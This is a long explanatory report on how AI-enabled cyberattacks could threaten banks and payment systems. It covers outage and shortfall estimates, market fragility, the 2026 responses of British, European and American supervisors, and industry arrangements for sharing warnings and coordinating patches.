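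An outage at a market infrastructure could cause a different kind of shortage. CHIPS, an American payment system, and CLS, which settles currency trades, greatly reduce the cash their members need by offsetting payments against each other. If one bank owes another $100 million and is owed $90 million, only $10 million has to move. Without offsetting, the two banks would have to make $190 million of payments. The study estimated that if banks replaced these services with ordinary Fedwire payments, they would have to process extra payments worth about three times their daily reserves, on average.

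### Would the shortage bankrupt anyone?

Eisenbach and colleagues also asked what would happen if the missing money turned into actual losses, for example because customers disputed payments or trades fell through. At a badly affected bank (the 95th percentile), the shortfall could equal as much as 37% of tier-1 capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses first. That would be a severe loss, but the bank would still have most of its capital.

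Even this is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary outage, because most late payments eventually arrive. One day without payments from one large bank is therefore unlikely to bankrupt many others directly. That would take a longer outage, records so damaged that nobody could agree who owed what, or forced sales that caused further losses.

Cyber incidents cause larger losses when they affect several firms at once, according to work by Aldasoro and others cited by Eisenbach and colleagues. The same work found that complete business disruptions are the rarest type of incident but the most expensive. In a separate study covering 16 years and more than 70 large banks, Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that cyber risk could account for up to a third of a bank's operational value-at-risk, a measure of how much it might lose in a very bad year from causes such as fraud, errors and system failures.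 These are losses at individual firms, so they leave out most of what would make a crisis systemic. In May 2026 the IMF warned that extreme losses from cyber incidents could cause funding strains, raise doubts about firms' solvency and disrupt wider markets.

### How much does AI change these estimates?

All the payment data in the Fedwire study predate current AI. This is a limited problem because the study calculates what happens after an attack has succeeded, and the same payments go missing whether a person or an AI model found the way in. AI mainly affects how often such attacks succeed and how many banks they hit, so the supplier and small-bank scenarios are more relevant now than in 2018, when attacking dozens of banks at once would have taken a large team.

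The dollar figures are more out of date because they depend on banks' reserves, the money they keep at the central bank, which were unusually high in 2018. The Federal Reserve's asset purchases after the 2008 crisis had greatly increased those reserves, and the ratio of daily payments to reserves had fallen a hundredfold. Banks with smaller reserves would run short sooner.

Outsiders can't easily update the study. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk financial stability and the payments system* points out that this kind of research often requires non-public data on individual institutions or transactions. Central banks have the data, but much of their recent work consists of exercises. In its 2026 cyber stress test, the Bank of England asks firms how they would respond to the loss of a global cloud provider, and it plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. Exercises can show what people would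 decide to do, which a model has to assume, but they don't produce a comparable estimate of how far a shortage would spread.

### If it is so dangerous, why hasn't it happened?

No cyber incident has yet caused a systemic financial crisis, despite a series of thefts and outages in the autumn of 2026. British financial firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly figure in five years, according to Realtid's *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar*. The Binance theft that month was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever reported. In early November, the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa confirmed that attackers had stolen about €100 million from one of its own accounts, reportedly after getting in through a supplier. Cloud services and some systems at America's largest bank also failed that autumn.

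These outages were short, which is a convincing explanation for why they did not lead to disaster. The Fedwire study assumes that a top-five bank sends no payments for a full day, and neither the Chase bug nor the Cloudflare outage came close to that. These outages therefore provide little evidence about what a five-day outage would do.

One reason past outages have not become financial crises is that the banks' records survived. Customers sometimes paid twice or saw money disappear for a while, but the banks could work out afterwards what had happened. Thefts are also easier to deal with, because a bank that loses €100 million from its own account knows the size of the loss, and its customers' balances are still correct. If an attacker quietly altered those balances for weeks before anyone noticed, the bank might be unable to tell which figures were right, since its backups might contain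 the altered ones too. That would be much harder to do than switching off a system, which may be part of the reason it hasn't happened.

Lucky timing is a weaker explanation for why the autumn's short outages did not cause a crisis, since markets were nervous around the same time. In the week before the Bank of England's report of 26 November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost over $4 trillion in value, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. Several of the outages happened in or shortly before that week.

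Central banks also help to prevent crises by lending to banks. The nearest precedent for a payments black hole is 11 September 2001, when the attacks damaged banks' offices and communications in lower Manhattan. Some banks could receive payments but had trouble sending them, others became cautious, and coordination between them broke down. The Federal Reserve lent banks large sums, and payments recovered. In the earlier example, a £1 billion loan would let Bank B finish its payments, and B could repay it once Bank A was working again.

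Central bank lending will probably work again if the problem is only a shortage of cash. But lending can't repair a damaged ledger, and a bank that can't show which bonds it owns may be unable to offer them as security. Eisenbach and colleagues thought the authorities might also need other measures, such as a bank holiday to give firms time to restore their systems, or a temporary suspension of rules on how much cash banks must hold.

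Hostile states have had years to try the worst kind of attack, so the lack of a crisis so far is some evidence that such an attack is difficult. But almost all of that evidence comes from a time when attackers had weaker tools.

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, has warned that repeated attacks on banks and payment systems could eventually damage the economy, Realtid reports. This could happen even if no single attack caused a crisis.

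### What if markets are already falling?

The Bank of England's summer and autumn reports describe a financial system less able to absorb a shock. In July the Bank said that several weaknesses, including high share prices, government debt and risky lending, had become more likely to cause trouble at the same time. Hedge funds had borrowed much more to invest in shares. The Bank warned that a cyberattack at such a time could amplify the stress.

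Borrowing turns small losses into forced sales. Suppose a fund owns £100 million of shares, bought with £80 million of borrowed money and £20 million of its own. Its lender allows it to hold shares worth up to five times its own money. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth £95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to £15 million. It may now hold only £75 million of shares, so it has to sell £20 million. A fund with the same holdings that borrowed £50 million and keeps to twice its own money would have to sell only £5 million after the same fall.

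High share prices make a fall more likely, and much of the market depends on hopes for AI. Companies linked to AI make up just over half the value of the S&P 500, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Britská centrální banka varovala před riziky investic do AI pro finanční trhy*. The Bank of England estimated in July that a sharp fall in AI shares could take up to 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) reports. The estimate does not cover the effects of a cyberattack.

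Markets have coped so far. When the conflict in the Middle East began in 2026, hedge funds cut their borrowing, which made British government bond prices swing more. The Bank of England said that markets absorbed this because the repo market kept working. In a repo, a firm sells a bond and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, so it can meet a short-term need for cash without giving up the bond permanently.

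A cyberattack could stop funds from borrowing against their bonds. These loans, called repos, depend on a system that moves the bonds and the cash, like the one that firms were cut off from in the Bank's 2024 cyber stress test. Most firms could put off some of their trades in a calm week, but when lenders are demanding money, a fund that can't use its bonds to raise cash may have to sell whatever it still can, such as American shares. Those sales would push down share prices even though the stock market's own systems were working.

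The autumn fall in share prices was a mild version of the market part of this scenario. Milliken and Seers report that major indices fell by around 4–6% over three months, with limited effects on other markets. World Journal reports that the Bank thought some hedge funds had made the swings worse by reducing their borrowing. The Bank said that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could force investors to sell in other markets, including government debt. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also warns about investors in government bonds who use borrowed money and react quickly to news.

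An accidental outage would happen at the worst moment only by bad luck. Suppose an accident stops payments for several days once every 20 years, and markets are fragile one week in ten. If the two are unrelated, an outage would hit fragile markets about once every 200 years. If an attacker waits for a fragile week, every outage they cause would.

Cyberattacks and a fall in AI share prices may also be related risks. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Bailey discussed both cyberattacks and a possible bubble in AI investments in a speech on 9 November, and said that concerns about AI might put public trust in it in doubt. A destructive attack that used AI could lead governments to restrict the models. Investors might then value AI companies less, and banks would have to deal with the attack and the market fall at the same time.

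British and euro area banks are well placed to absorb losses, according to their central banks. Aktuálně.cz reports that on 26 November the Bank of England announced a cut of 0.3 percentage points in banks' capital requirements, which it expected to free about £100 billion for lending. The cut leaves banks somewhat less protected against losses from forced sales or disputed payments. It makes almost no difference to the earlier steps, because extra capital wouldn't help a bank send a payment while its systems were down.

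## What are supervisors asking each firm to do?

Extra capital doesn't get a bank's computers running again after an attack, so most of what supervisors asked of individual firms in 2026 concerns the computers and the people who look after them. British and European supervisors both want firms to know what software they run, patch it faster, watch their networks, check that their suppliers are ready and be able to recover from a serious attack. They differ mainly in how much pressure they apply. The ECB gave its banks a deadline, while the British authorities have mostly explained what existing rules require.

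### Britain spells out its existing rules

In their joint statement of 15 May, the FCA, the Treasury and the Bank of England listed five areas in which firms should be taking active steps:

- **Governance and strategy.** Boards should understand the risk well enough to direct money at it, including for systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.
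- **Vulnerabilities.** Firms should be able to sort and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, while limiting the risk that the fixes themselves cause trouble.
- **Third parties.** Firms should know which outside applications, libraries and services are part of their networks, and be ready for suppliers to report many flaws at once.
- **Protection.** Firms should limit what an attacker's model could reach, and consider automated defences that work about as fast as the attack.
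- **Response and recovery.** Firms should be able to recover quickly, and should consider the cyber resilience practices that the regulators published in October 2025.

The authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules to frontier AI, which can matter as much as a new rule. Under a rule that requires banks to manage their risks effectively, a bank that still takes 12 days to install an urgent patch may fall below the standard if attackers get faster.

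On 2 September the FCA published a review of how firms were using the models and preparing for attacks. It consists of what firms reported and questions for other firms to ask themselves, and it has no legal force either. Its most practical finding is about which flaws to fix first. Firms said that AI models can combine several flaws rated as low severity into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal employees' usernames, another might allow unlimited password guesses, and a third might let any employee's account read payment files. A bank that fixes flaws in order of severity would leave all three until last. Several firms said they now pay more attention to the disruption that a whole attack path could cause.

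Some firms had started with small trials, partly to find out which of their processes would become overloaded first. Even after experts rejected a large share of a model's findings, the remaining real flaws could put heavy pressure on the teams that fix them. The FCA therefore suggested that firms look for bottlenecks in checking, testing and installing fixes, and ask their main suppliers how they are preparing for more patches.

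The Bank of England published an article on the same day about the tools and controls that firms put around a model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that the Bank saw advantages in modular designs, which make it easier to compare and replace models. Easier replacement would also help if a faulty update affected a model that many banks use, unless they all switched to the same replacement.

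### What would the British consultation change?

The joint consultation that the FCA, the PRA and the Bank opened on 19 November is much more detailed. Firms have until 26 February 2027 to respond. According to A&O Shearman, the guidance would apply to banks, insurers, market infrastructures and those firms supervised only by the FCA that already have to follow its operational resilience rules, but not to the British branches of overseas firms. It would clarify how existing rules on governance, operational risk and suppliers apply to cyberattacks, without creating new ones.

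The regulators would expect every firm covered to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes what good security should achieve and gives indicators for judging whether an organisation achieves it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that firms would use it to develop their defences and to assess how mature those defences are. A shared framework makes it easier for a supervisor to notice that one bank's security is much weaker than its competitors', though a bank can still overrate its own security.

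ITPro reports that the draft guidance encourages real-time monitoring, an up-to-date inventory of systems and what they depend on, and two principles for limiting access. Under "least privilege", each person or program gets only the access it needs. Under "zero trust", a device has to prove its identity even if it is already inside the bank's network. Both are meant to slow an attacker who has already gained some access, and AISI's tests start from that point. The Astra models still took control of a hardened network in those tests, so monitoring may matter more than limiting access, provided somebody acts on the alerts.

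The hardest request to meet is about recovery. The regulators want firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*. Restoring systems and data this way onto clean machines is called a bare-metal rebuild. A bank's suppliers can replace its software but not its customers' balances. To restore those, the bank needs a record that the attacker couldn't reach, such as an offline copy, and a way to add the payments made since that record was made.

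The regulators also published "effective practices" for cyber risks related to AI. Financial News notes that these are non-binding and are not part of the consultation. Firms can therefore comment formally only on the general guidance.

Guidance can have consequences even without new rules. Katharine Braddick, the PRA's chief executive, said just before the consultation that the PRA would give operational and cyber resilience materially greater weight in its supervision, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Britain also holds senior managers personally responsible for their areas of a firm. After an attack, they may have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent it. A&O Shearman expects the guidance to shape how supervisors judge those steps, so a manager who ignored it would need a good reason.

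The firmest new British requirements cover the reporting of incidents and important supplier arrangements, and have little to do with AI. The PRA and the FCA published the final rules in March 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the rules take effect on 18 March 2027. According to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*, banks and larger firms will have to make a first report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable. Payment service providers will have four hours. A final report is due within 30 working days of the incident's resolution, or within 60 if the firm can't meet that deadline.

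Firms won't have to report near misses. That saves them a lot of paperwork, because a large bank fends off attacks all the time. But if an attacker tries the same exploit at 20 banks and succeeds at one, the regulators may receive only one report, which would look like an attack on a single bank. They would learn about the other 19 only if those banks shared the information voluntarily.

### The ECB sets a deadline

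The ECB was more direct. On 7 July, Claudia Buch, chair of its Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executive of every bank that the ECB supervises directly (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). Each of the 110 or so banks had until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and dates.

Buch's legal basis was the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025. It sets binding requirements for how financial firms manage IT risks, test their systems, report incidents and deal with suppliers. Buch wrote that AI made existing risks materialise faster and on a larger scale, rather than bringing entirely new ones. The new requirement was for every bank to explain, by the same date, what it would do about these risks.

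The plans had to cover quick repairs and longer projects. In the short term, Buch wanted banks to start with anything an outsider can reach, such as internet-facing systems and connections to suppliers, and move on to cloud services and machines on their own premises. Banks should check that they have enough staff for more frequent patching, and that their contracts require suppliers to make urgent fixes. In the longer term, they should replace outdated technology and segment their networks, on the assumption that attackers will get past the outer defences. Buch also suggested exercises that simulate a cloud service failure or an attack that uses unknown flaws to compromise much of the bank.

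To give banks more time, the ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changing inspections case by case. It was also open to adjusting the timing of some repairs that supervisors had requested earlier, if these were unrelated to the new priorities and needed the same specialists. This is sensible because in many banks the same people do the patching and answer supervisors' questions about it.

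Euronews (2026) reported that after the deadline, the ECB would discuss each plan with the bank concerned and compare plans across the sector for common weaknesses and good practices. This comparison may be more useful than any individual plan because it could reveal, for instance, that 40 banks are relying on the same three specialist firms.

The consequences for a bank with a poor plan are less clear. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) reports that the ECB had not scheduled any penalties but could use the plans to compare banks and step in where it found shortcomings. On 19 November the ECB announced its supervisory priorities for 2027 to 2029, with fixing serious weaknesses in IT risk management second, after resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks. ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará*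 (2026) reports that the ECB plans on-site inspections of cybersecurity and supplier management, and will assess how banks respond to AI-based threats. Banks may therefore have to show inspectors that the measures they promised in October work.

### What about insurers and investment firms?

The ECB's letter went only to large banks. On 31 July, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, addressed the wider financial sector. Their statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), encourages firms to adjust how they prevent attacks, detect them and manage the consequences. It calls on firms to act without delay but sets no specific deadline, and its annex of suggested measures adds no requirements to DORA.

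Some of the suggestions would still change how firms work. The ESAs thought annual penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a firm, may be too infrequent when attackers can probe all year and learn from each failure. They also pointed out that many continuity plans assume a single system will fail, but AI could help an attacker exploit several different systems at once.

The ESAs recommended that firms look into automatic patching for high-risk systems and aim to extend it to their backups. If a backup is left unpatched, an attacker who broke into the main system can use the same flaw to break into the backup. But if a bank patches both at the same time and the patch is faulty, it may lose both. The ESAs therefore also wanted clear criteria for what to patch automatically, sufficient testing, a planned schedule and a way to reverse the change. For instance, a bank could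 patch the main system first and the backup a day later, accepting that the backup would be exposed for one more day.

The ESAs also advised firms to keep their source code confidential, because a model can search leaked code for flaws. This makes it harder for a firm to decide how much code to share with a model it uses for defence.

### The United States, the Asia-Pacific centres and the FSB

American supervisors have been less public about their demands. Reuters reported in October that the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had been questioning banks about AI. Examiners' questions have no published industry-wide deadline, but banks can't ignore them because examiners have the power to demand information. Examiners' findings are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how strict the examiners are.

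InfoCom reports that on the day of the ECB's letter, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, publicly stressed responsible adoption of AI and lighter treatment of low-risk uses. Bowman was mostly discussing how banks should govern the AI they use themselves, while Buch was writing about AI that others use against them, so the two views are compatible. American banks have also been required since 2022 to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

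Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has issued an advisory on the risks of frontier AI models, and the Australian government has published material on what the models mean for cyber security. Buch included both in a list of references for European banks. This advice is not specific to finance, but banks in both countries must also follow older, binding rules from their financial supervisors. Singapore requires banks to be able to restore a critical system within four hours, and Australia's prudential regulator requires them to report a material security incident within 72 hours. Japan's Financial Services Agency issued cybersecurity guidelines for the financial sector in 2024, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has had a framework for assessing banks' cyber defences since 2016.

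Internationally, the FSB consulted in June on twelve sound practices, one of which deals with cyber risk, and planned a final report for the autumn. The practices won't be binding, but supervisors use the FSB's work. The British consultation draws on some of it, as well as on DORA and work by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks.

| Who asked | What they issued | Legal force | Date for firms | What is new |
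|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK authorities | Joint statement, 15 May | No new expectations | None | Applies existing messages to frontier AI |
| FCA | Review, 2 September | None | None | Firms' experience, with questions for others |
| FCA, PRA and Bank of England | Consultation, 19 November | Guidance on existing rules, once final | Comments by 26 February 2027 | A common benchmark; rebuilding from scratch |
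| FCA and PRA | Reporting rules, March | Binding | In force on 18 March 2027 | A single framework for reporting incidents |
| ECB | Letter to large banks, 7 July | Supervisory request based on DORA; no penalties scheduled | Plan due 31 October 2026 | A plan from every bank, compared across the sector |
| ESAs | Statement, 31 July | Encouragement to apply DORA | "Without delay" | Suggestions for all types of financial firm |
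| US bank supervisors | Questions to banks | Examiners can require answers | Set bank by bank | AI as a subject of supervision |
| FSB | Twelve sound practices | Not binding | None | A shared international reference |

An international bank may be subject to several of these at once. The content overlaps enough that one good patching programme could satisfy supervisors in both London and Frankfurt, but the reporting deadlines differ. If an attack disrupts services in three places, the bank may have to notify EU authorities within four hours of classifying the incident as major, British regulators within 24 hours of deciding that it is reportable, and American ones within 36 hours. Its staff would have to write these reports while they were busy responding to the attack.

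### Is this just the old rules again?

It largely is, as the regulators themselves say. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA defended the approach in November, saying "Our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like, according to LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow*. In the consultation's cost-benefit analysis, the regulators also said they expected the clearer guidance to lead firms to review their arrangements and fix gaps where necessary.

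The best evidence for this approach is that many firms still fall short of the existing standards, and a new requirement won't in itself make them safer. In its latest annual review of the banks it supervises, the ECB found deficiencies at 92% of them, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. Supervisors usually find some problems, so the 92% may include many banks with only minor ones, but the poor scores are harder to dismiss.

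But the same figures suggest that asking again may not be enough. Buch had to remind banks to deal with weaknesses that supervisors found in earlier inspections and in the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, so these banks already knew what was wrong. Few firms seem to need convincing of the threat either. In a Bank of England survey, 88% of respondents thought frontier AI's hacking abilities would affect their own risks at least moderately within two years, The Paypers reports. This figure is a forecast and combines mildly concerned firms with alarmed ones, so it doesn't measure how well prepared they are.

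Clearer guidance is much less useful to a firm that has too few engineers, or an old system that nobody can safely change, than to one that doesn't know what to do. The FCA's own review found that organisational readiness was the main difficulty. A deadline can help with this because it forces a board to decide how much to spend and who is responsible, which is the strongest argument for the ECB's approach. According to InfoCom, Bailey called the ECB's warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach, based on sharing knowledge of vulnerabilities and on cooperation between supervisors and banks.

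A deadline for a plan has weaknesses too. It rewards banks for what they can write down by October. Plans also go out of date, and banks were still drafting theirs when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the ECB's follow-up inspections will probably matter more than the documents. The British approach is slower. The consultation closes at the end of February 2027, and final guidance can't arrive before then. By about that time, attackers could be able to download an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Firms can start working from the draft guidance now.

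The ECB, the ESAs and the British authorities' May statement set no deadline for installing a patch. Critics could reasonably call this vague when attackers need only hours, but a single deadline would be hard to get right. Two days might be too slow for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting on an internet-facing system, and dangerously fast for a change to the software that records every account. Rushed testing makes outages more likely, as in the earlier example. A deadline could work for a narrow group of cases, such as internet-facing systems with a known exploit, with banks left to judge the rest.

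### Can small firms do all this?

Much of the work takes nearly as much staff time at a small firm as at a large one. Suppose it takes three full-time specialists to keep an inventory, check an AI model's findings and run recovery tests. They would be 0.03% of the staff at a bank with 10,000 employees, but 5% at a firm of 60. The FCA suggested that people with cyber, technology and business experience should assess what a model finds. At a small firm, this could be one person who also handles routine IT support.

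Regulators mainly ask firms to take proportionate measures. The ESAs said that a "one-size-fits-all approach" would be neither proportionate nor efficient, and DORA tells firms to take account of their size, risks and complexity. For example, a small firm might start with basic automated scans while a large one moves to continuous monitoring. The FCA aimed its September review particularly at small and medium-sized firms so that they could learn from others without running expensive trials. It also simplified the new incident reports, and says that most of the firms it alone supervises will fill in a short form.

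The ECB addressed its letter only to large banks, but formal demands on smaller European banks may still grow. National supervisors, including Germany's BaFin, will probably make similar demands of the banks they oversee, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*. BaFin has already warned about AI-enabled threats and assigned more staff and money to supervising cyber risk.

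Proportionality makes sense if a small firm's failure does little damage, but it is less convincing when AI allows one attacker to target many small firms in the same week. The Fedwire study showed that certain groups of small banks can cause trouble for a very large one. Lighter requirements might be reasonable for each of those banks individually and still leave the system exposed.

Stricter rules would not solve this, because a small bank often can't do the work itself. If it buys its core software, it can install patches promptly and keep an offline copy of its records, but it can't write the patches. Buch wanted supplier contracts to provide for urgent fixes. A large bank may be able to negotiate that, but a small one usually has to accept the cloud provider's standard terms. Its security then depends mostly on how good its suppliers are and on whether someone with more expertise warns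 it in time.

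## How do firms and authorities defend together?

Small banks will often depend on warnings from competitors that found a flaw or suffered an attack first, but those competitors have little to gain from sharing them.

### Why would a bank keep quiet?

Suppose one of the 20 banks in the earlier example stops an intruder, works out how they got in, and closes the gap. A warning would then mainly help the other 19. To send one, the bank has to take people off the clean-up, pay lawyers to check what it may reveal, and risk the story reaching its customers. Some customers may leave, even if the bank is no less secure than others that kept quiet or never noticed their own intruders. A frank account of what went wrong could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

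Suppose one of 20 banks can warn the others at a cost of £100,000. The warning would save each of the other 19 banks £20,000 on average. It would also save the bank that gives it £30,000, because the others would be more likely to stay open and pay what they owe it. The total saving of £410,000 exceeds the cost, but the bank giving the warning would save less than it spends, so it keeps quiet.

A joint arrangement can make warnings cheaper to send. If a trusted intermediary removes the bank's name and everyone uses the same short form, the warning might cost only £20,000, and the bank is better off sending it. A group can also exclude banks that never share. If each of the other 19 banks sends one such warning a year, membership is worth £380,000 a year, and it makes sense to spend £100,000 to stay in. But the threat of exclusion works only if the other banks can tell when one is withholding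 a warning, which they usually can't.

A bank that cuts its security budget keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage if attackers go on to harm other banks. Adrian and colleagues gave this limited incentive to invest in security as one reason for governments and firms to work together on cyber risk.

AI gives firms another reason to cooperate. If 20 banks use similar AI models to search the same open-source library for flaws, they pay for the same search 20 times, and the library's maintainers may receive 20 reports of the same flaw.

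### Britain's two groups

The main British forum is the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). It has about 25 members, including banks, insurers, market infrastructures, the financial authorities and the NCSC. Senior executives of the PRA and of UK Finance, the industry's trade association, co-chair the group, according to the Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector*. The group is based on the idea that a firm can't be resilient alone, as Oakes (2025) argued in a speech to its conference.

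One of CMORG's co-chairs wrote on the UK Finance website that the group helps ensure "altruistic and rapid sharing of information" during an incident. Altruism is unreliable when a bank is in trouble, but CMORG also makes sharing easier because its members know each other before a crisis starts and have somewhere to send a warning. The Financial Services Cyber Collaboration Centre, a partnership that CMORG leads, analyses information about threats and incidents and shares it with the sector. A separate framework sets out how firms and government work together when an incident spreads beyond one firm. CMORG also keeps a register of the sector's main operational risks, which members updated in May 2025, according to UK Finance.

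In May 2026 CMORG brought firms and authorities together with AISI to discuss the new models, and in June it published guidance that the NCSC helped develop. CMORG thought repair times might have to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Much of the guidance is about what each firm should do on its own, but FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) reports that CMORG also wants firms to contact suppliers and sector partners early, join trusted intelligence-sharing groups, and plan for large-scale coordinated patching across connected systems.

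Coordinated patching could keep one faulty patch from stopping 20 banks on the same night. Under a joint plan, two banks could install a new patch first, six more the next day and the remaining 12 the day after. If the first two reported trouble, the others would hold off. Banks that patched early would face a greater risk of an outage, and those that patched late a greater risk of attack, so the banks would have to take turns going first.

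CMORG can't require firms to use its guidance and tools, which the Bank says are neither rules nor supervisory expectations. Firms outside the group can read the June guidance, but they don't take part when members discuss an incident.

The second group is a narrower forum that the Bank of England opened in July, where firms share what they have learned from using frontier AI for defence. According to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the forum's members are systemically important banks and market infrastructures that belong to UK-headquartered groups, and the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part.

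A bank might hesitate to describe a failed experiment to its supervisors. The Bank makes this easier by publishing general themes without naming firms and by stating that the articles set no new expectations, but supervisors can still remember what a bank told them.

The forum's article of 2 September is about the "harness", meaning the tools, data, workflows and controls around a defensive model. The Bank of England reports that no single kind of harness seems to be a complete solution yet. A harness from the model's developer may fit the model well but fall short when a bank needs results specific to its own systems. A bank can build its own or adapt open-source tools, but it then needs engineers to maintain them. It can also add a coordinating layer that sends the search to one tool and the checking to another, then passes the results to a person.

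Firms generally saw more risk in letting a model work directly on live networks, especially with its safeguards against hacking removed. Many are therefore trying models on isolated copies of their systems. They can also build limits into the harness, such as blocking the model from reading parts of the code or requiring a person to approve certain steps.

Banks can share this kind of knowledge at relatively little risk, because it shows how a bank works without showing where it is weak. The article would be more useful if it gave detection rates and costs. Without them, a bank can use it to design a harness but can't tell which design finds the most flaws for the money.

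### One flaw in a library that many banks use

Suppose the example bank's model finds an overflow bug in an open-source library for reading payment messages. The other 19 banks also use the library, mostly inside products they bought. The dates below are invented, but the order of events follows the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw learn about it before the public does.

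| Day | Who is told | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few of the bank's own staff | Reproduce the fault on an isolated copy and block unusually long messages |
| 2 | The library's maintainers | Confirm the flaw and start on a patch |
| 5 | The NCSC, if the maintainers don't reply or many banks' payments are at risk | Helps to reach the maintainers and coordinate the work |
| 10 | Suppliers whose products contain the library | Test the draft patch and prepare their own updates |
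| 18 | The other banks, but only that an urgent update is two days away | Arrange staff and lift change freezes |
| 20 | Everyone | Maintainers and suppliers release the patch, and banks install it |
| 27 | Everyone | The bank publishes the technical details |

The maintainers fix the library, the suppliers put the fixed version into their products, and each bank installs the result. The bank that found the flaw doesn't have to write the patch, but sending a tested one with its report would help a great deal, since many maintainers already have a backlog.

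A bank has a much better reason to report a flaw in software that others maintain than to report a break-in. The maintainers' patch fixes the problem for the bank too, and finding a mistake in someone else's code is not embarrassing.

The other banks learn of the flaw late because most can't do much with the details, and every extra organisation that knows could leak them. If each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the flaw before the patch is ready, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ for *n* organisations. That is 2.5% for five organisations, 22% for 50 and 92% for 500.

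Even the notice on day 18 carries some risk. In October 2022 the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced an important fix a week ahead without describing the flaw, which helped users prepare. Today an attacker could use an AI model to search the named library for the flaw, so it might be safer to tell banks only that the update affects payment software.

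Work on an open-source fix can also reveal the flaw before the fix is released. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free library that many companies' programs use to log their activity. Attackers were using the flaw by 1 December, more than a week before most users heard about it. The maintainers had been working on the fix in public view, which may be how the attackers learned of it. China's industry ministry later suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not telling it about the flaw promptly. A bank that operates in several countries may therefore have more than one government wanting early notice.

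Secrecy may also protect firms for less time than it once did. The IMF's figure for the share of flaws exploited almost immediately rose from about 20% in 2018 to over 70% in 2026, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026). If one bank's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model probably can too. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix them, which may be long enough for someone else to find the same flaw.

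If the bank sees that attackers are already using the flaw, it should immediately tell the other banks how to block long messages, without waiting for a patch. The attackers already know about the flaw, so secrecy would mostly keep their next victims from protecting themselves.

### American and international groups

The largest information-sharing network in finance is the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that dates from 1999 and has thousands of member firms in many countries. Members can send warnings anonymously, which removes much of the reputational risk. Firms and security agencies also use colour labels to show how far recipients may share information. Red information is only for the people who received it, amber can also go to others in their organisation and sometimes to its clients, and green can go to the wider community. CMORG's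 June guidance is labelled "clear", which means that anyone may read it.

FS-ISAC also worked with CMORG, UK Finance and the City of London Corporation to review existing guidance on generative AI and publish good practices in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *New guidance on AI risk for financial services firms*. The practices were useful for firms adopting AI, but they came a year before Mythos and focused on a different problem.

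Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has been urging companies across industries to join the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan, Mastercard, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others founded. The outreach began in July 2026 and covers more than 40 companies, including banks, water companies, telecoms firms, airlines and railways, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*. Members would share information about AI risks and work with the US government on safeguards. One source said the group aimed to be fully working by the end of the year.

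A power failure can stop a bank that has patched all its systems, so it makes sense for the alliance to include electricity suppliers. Companies in different industries also don't compete for the same customers, which should make them more open with each other. But a power company can't use most of what a bank knows about payment software. The alliance had not disclosed any results by August.

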